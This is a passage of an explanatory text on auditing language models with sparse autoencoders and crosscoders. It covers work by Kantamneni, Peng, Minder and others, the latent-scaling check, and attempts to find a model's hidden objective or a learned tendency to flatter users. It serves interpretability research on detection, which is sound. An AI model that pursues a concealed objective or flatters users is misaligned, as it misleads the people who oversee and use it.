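In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs for detection in the conditions where they seemed most likely to help. They trained classifiers with few examples, very unequal classes, or wrong labels, and also tested classifiers on data that differed from the training data. If an SAE has already separated the concepts, a classifier should need less data to find the right one. Classifiers that used SAEs performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary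 classifiers brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also appeared useful for finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

Absorption is one reason to expect such results. It leaves gaps in what a latent detects, while a supervised classifier can use the whole activation, including the residual. An auditor who has a known concept and a reasonable number of examples should therefore start with a supervised direction, and use an SAE only if it does better on new texts.

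### Discovery and action

Kenny Peng and colleagues responded to the negative results in a 2025 position paper, arguing that SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. Detection and steering benchmarks specify the concept in advance for every method, which removes the main advantage of a dictionary learned without labels. A supervised probe for deception, for example, can't reveal that a model also tends to recommend films.

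This explains the results on supervised baselines well. The audits test the claim about discovery more directly, with mixed results. An SAE helped auditors discover the unknown objective in the original game, but it had learned from documents that described the objective. In AuditBench the agent also had to discover an unknown behaviour, and SAEs helped in the AI regulation case. Over all 56 models, though, generating varied text openings revealed behaviours better than reading latents did.

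The experiments of Karvonen and colleagues are less relevant to discovery, because Claude had to judge a proposed cause instead of finding one. But they do raise doubt about the value of the discoveries. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to explain strange behaviour, such as a Russian answer to an English prompt. The cause in that case was faulty training data, which paired translated English prompts with answers in the original language. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. Although the tool was not an SAE, the same check applies to any factor that seems to have suggested a hypothesis.

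Peng and colleagues also recommend SAEs for finding patterns in social and health data. Researchers can test those patterns directly on the people or texts concerned, so the factor does not have to match anything the language model represents. An audit finding about the model does require that match, so success with social and health data is little evidence that SAEs work for audits. A discovery based on a wrong factor is still a useful starting point if the auditor then confirms the behaviour without relying on the SAE.

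### Factors that seem to belong to one model

Auditors may also want to find out how fine-tuning changed a model. A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE designed for this, takes the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and computes one set of coefficients, but each latent has two factors, one for each model. If a latent's factor is close to zero in the original model and large in the fine-tuned one, this suggests that fine-tuning introduced the feature.

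Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found that this reading is often wrong, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). The problem comes from the training objective. With *A* for the original model and *B* for the fine-tuned one, a simple version is

$$\tfrac12\|x^A-\hat x^A\|^2+\tfrac12\|x^B-\hat x^B\|^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j\big(\|w_j^A\|+\|w_j^B\|\big).$$

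The penalty can remove a factor from one model. Suppose both models represent a feature that is either on or off, with strength 0.4 in the original and 2 in the fine-tuned model. As in an ordinary SAE with a sparsity penalty, the latent's best contribution to each reconstruction is the feature's strength minus λ, or zero if that is negative. For λ = 0.5, the contributions are 0 and 1.5. The latent therefore appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model, although both models represent the feature.

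The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared feature in two. If the feature has strength 1 in both models, one shared latent adds a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two latents that are active on the same inputs, one with a factor only in *A* and the other only in *B*, add λ + λ = 2λ. They also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the objective has the same value either way. An auditor who looked only at the second latent would report a new feature.

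Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling, which measures how much of a latent's contribution is really present in each model. Let *r*(*x*) be a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. The best multiple of the fine-tuned factor for explaining it is

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,r(x)^{\top}w_j^B}{\sum_x h_j(x)^2\,\|w_j^B\|^2}.$$

In the first example, β is 0.4/1.5 for the original model and 2/1.5 for the fine-tuned one. Their ratio is 0.2, which recovers the true difference in strength. This version misses a split feature because the other latent already accounts for it in the original model. The check therefore also fits the factor to the original model's reconstruction, which still includes that latent's contribution.

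In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, many of the standard crosscoder's apparently new latents failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then replaced the size penalty with the BatchTopK rule, so weak factors no longer shrink to zero. Splitting a feature also uses two of the limited number of active latents instead of one, so training favors keeping it whole. The new crosscoder found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

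An audit's conclusion can depend on whether fine-tuning created a feature or strengthened an existing one. If a chat model has a latent for flattering the user and latent scaling gives a ratio of 0.2, fine-tuning amplified a feature the base model already had. Removing the fine-tuning data might therefore not remove the feature. The auditor should report the ratio instead of sorting latents into "old" and "new".

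Simpler comparisons may reveal the change without a dictionary. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another study by Minder and colleagues that gave an agent the plain differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A crosscoder therefore has to outperform this simpler method. The plain differences may be less informative after the broad training that turns a base model into a chat model, because the study used narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually clear traces.
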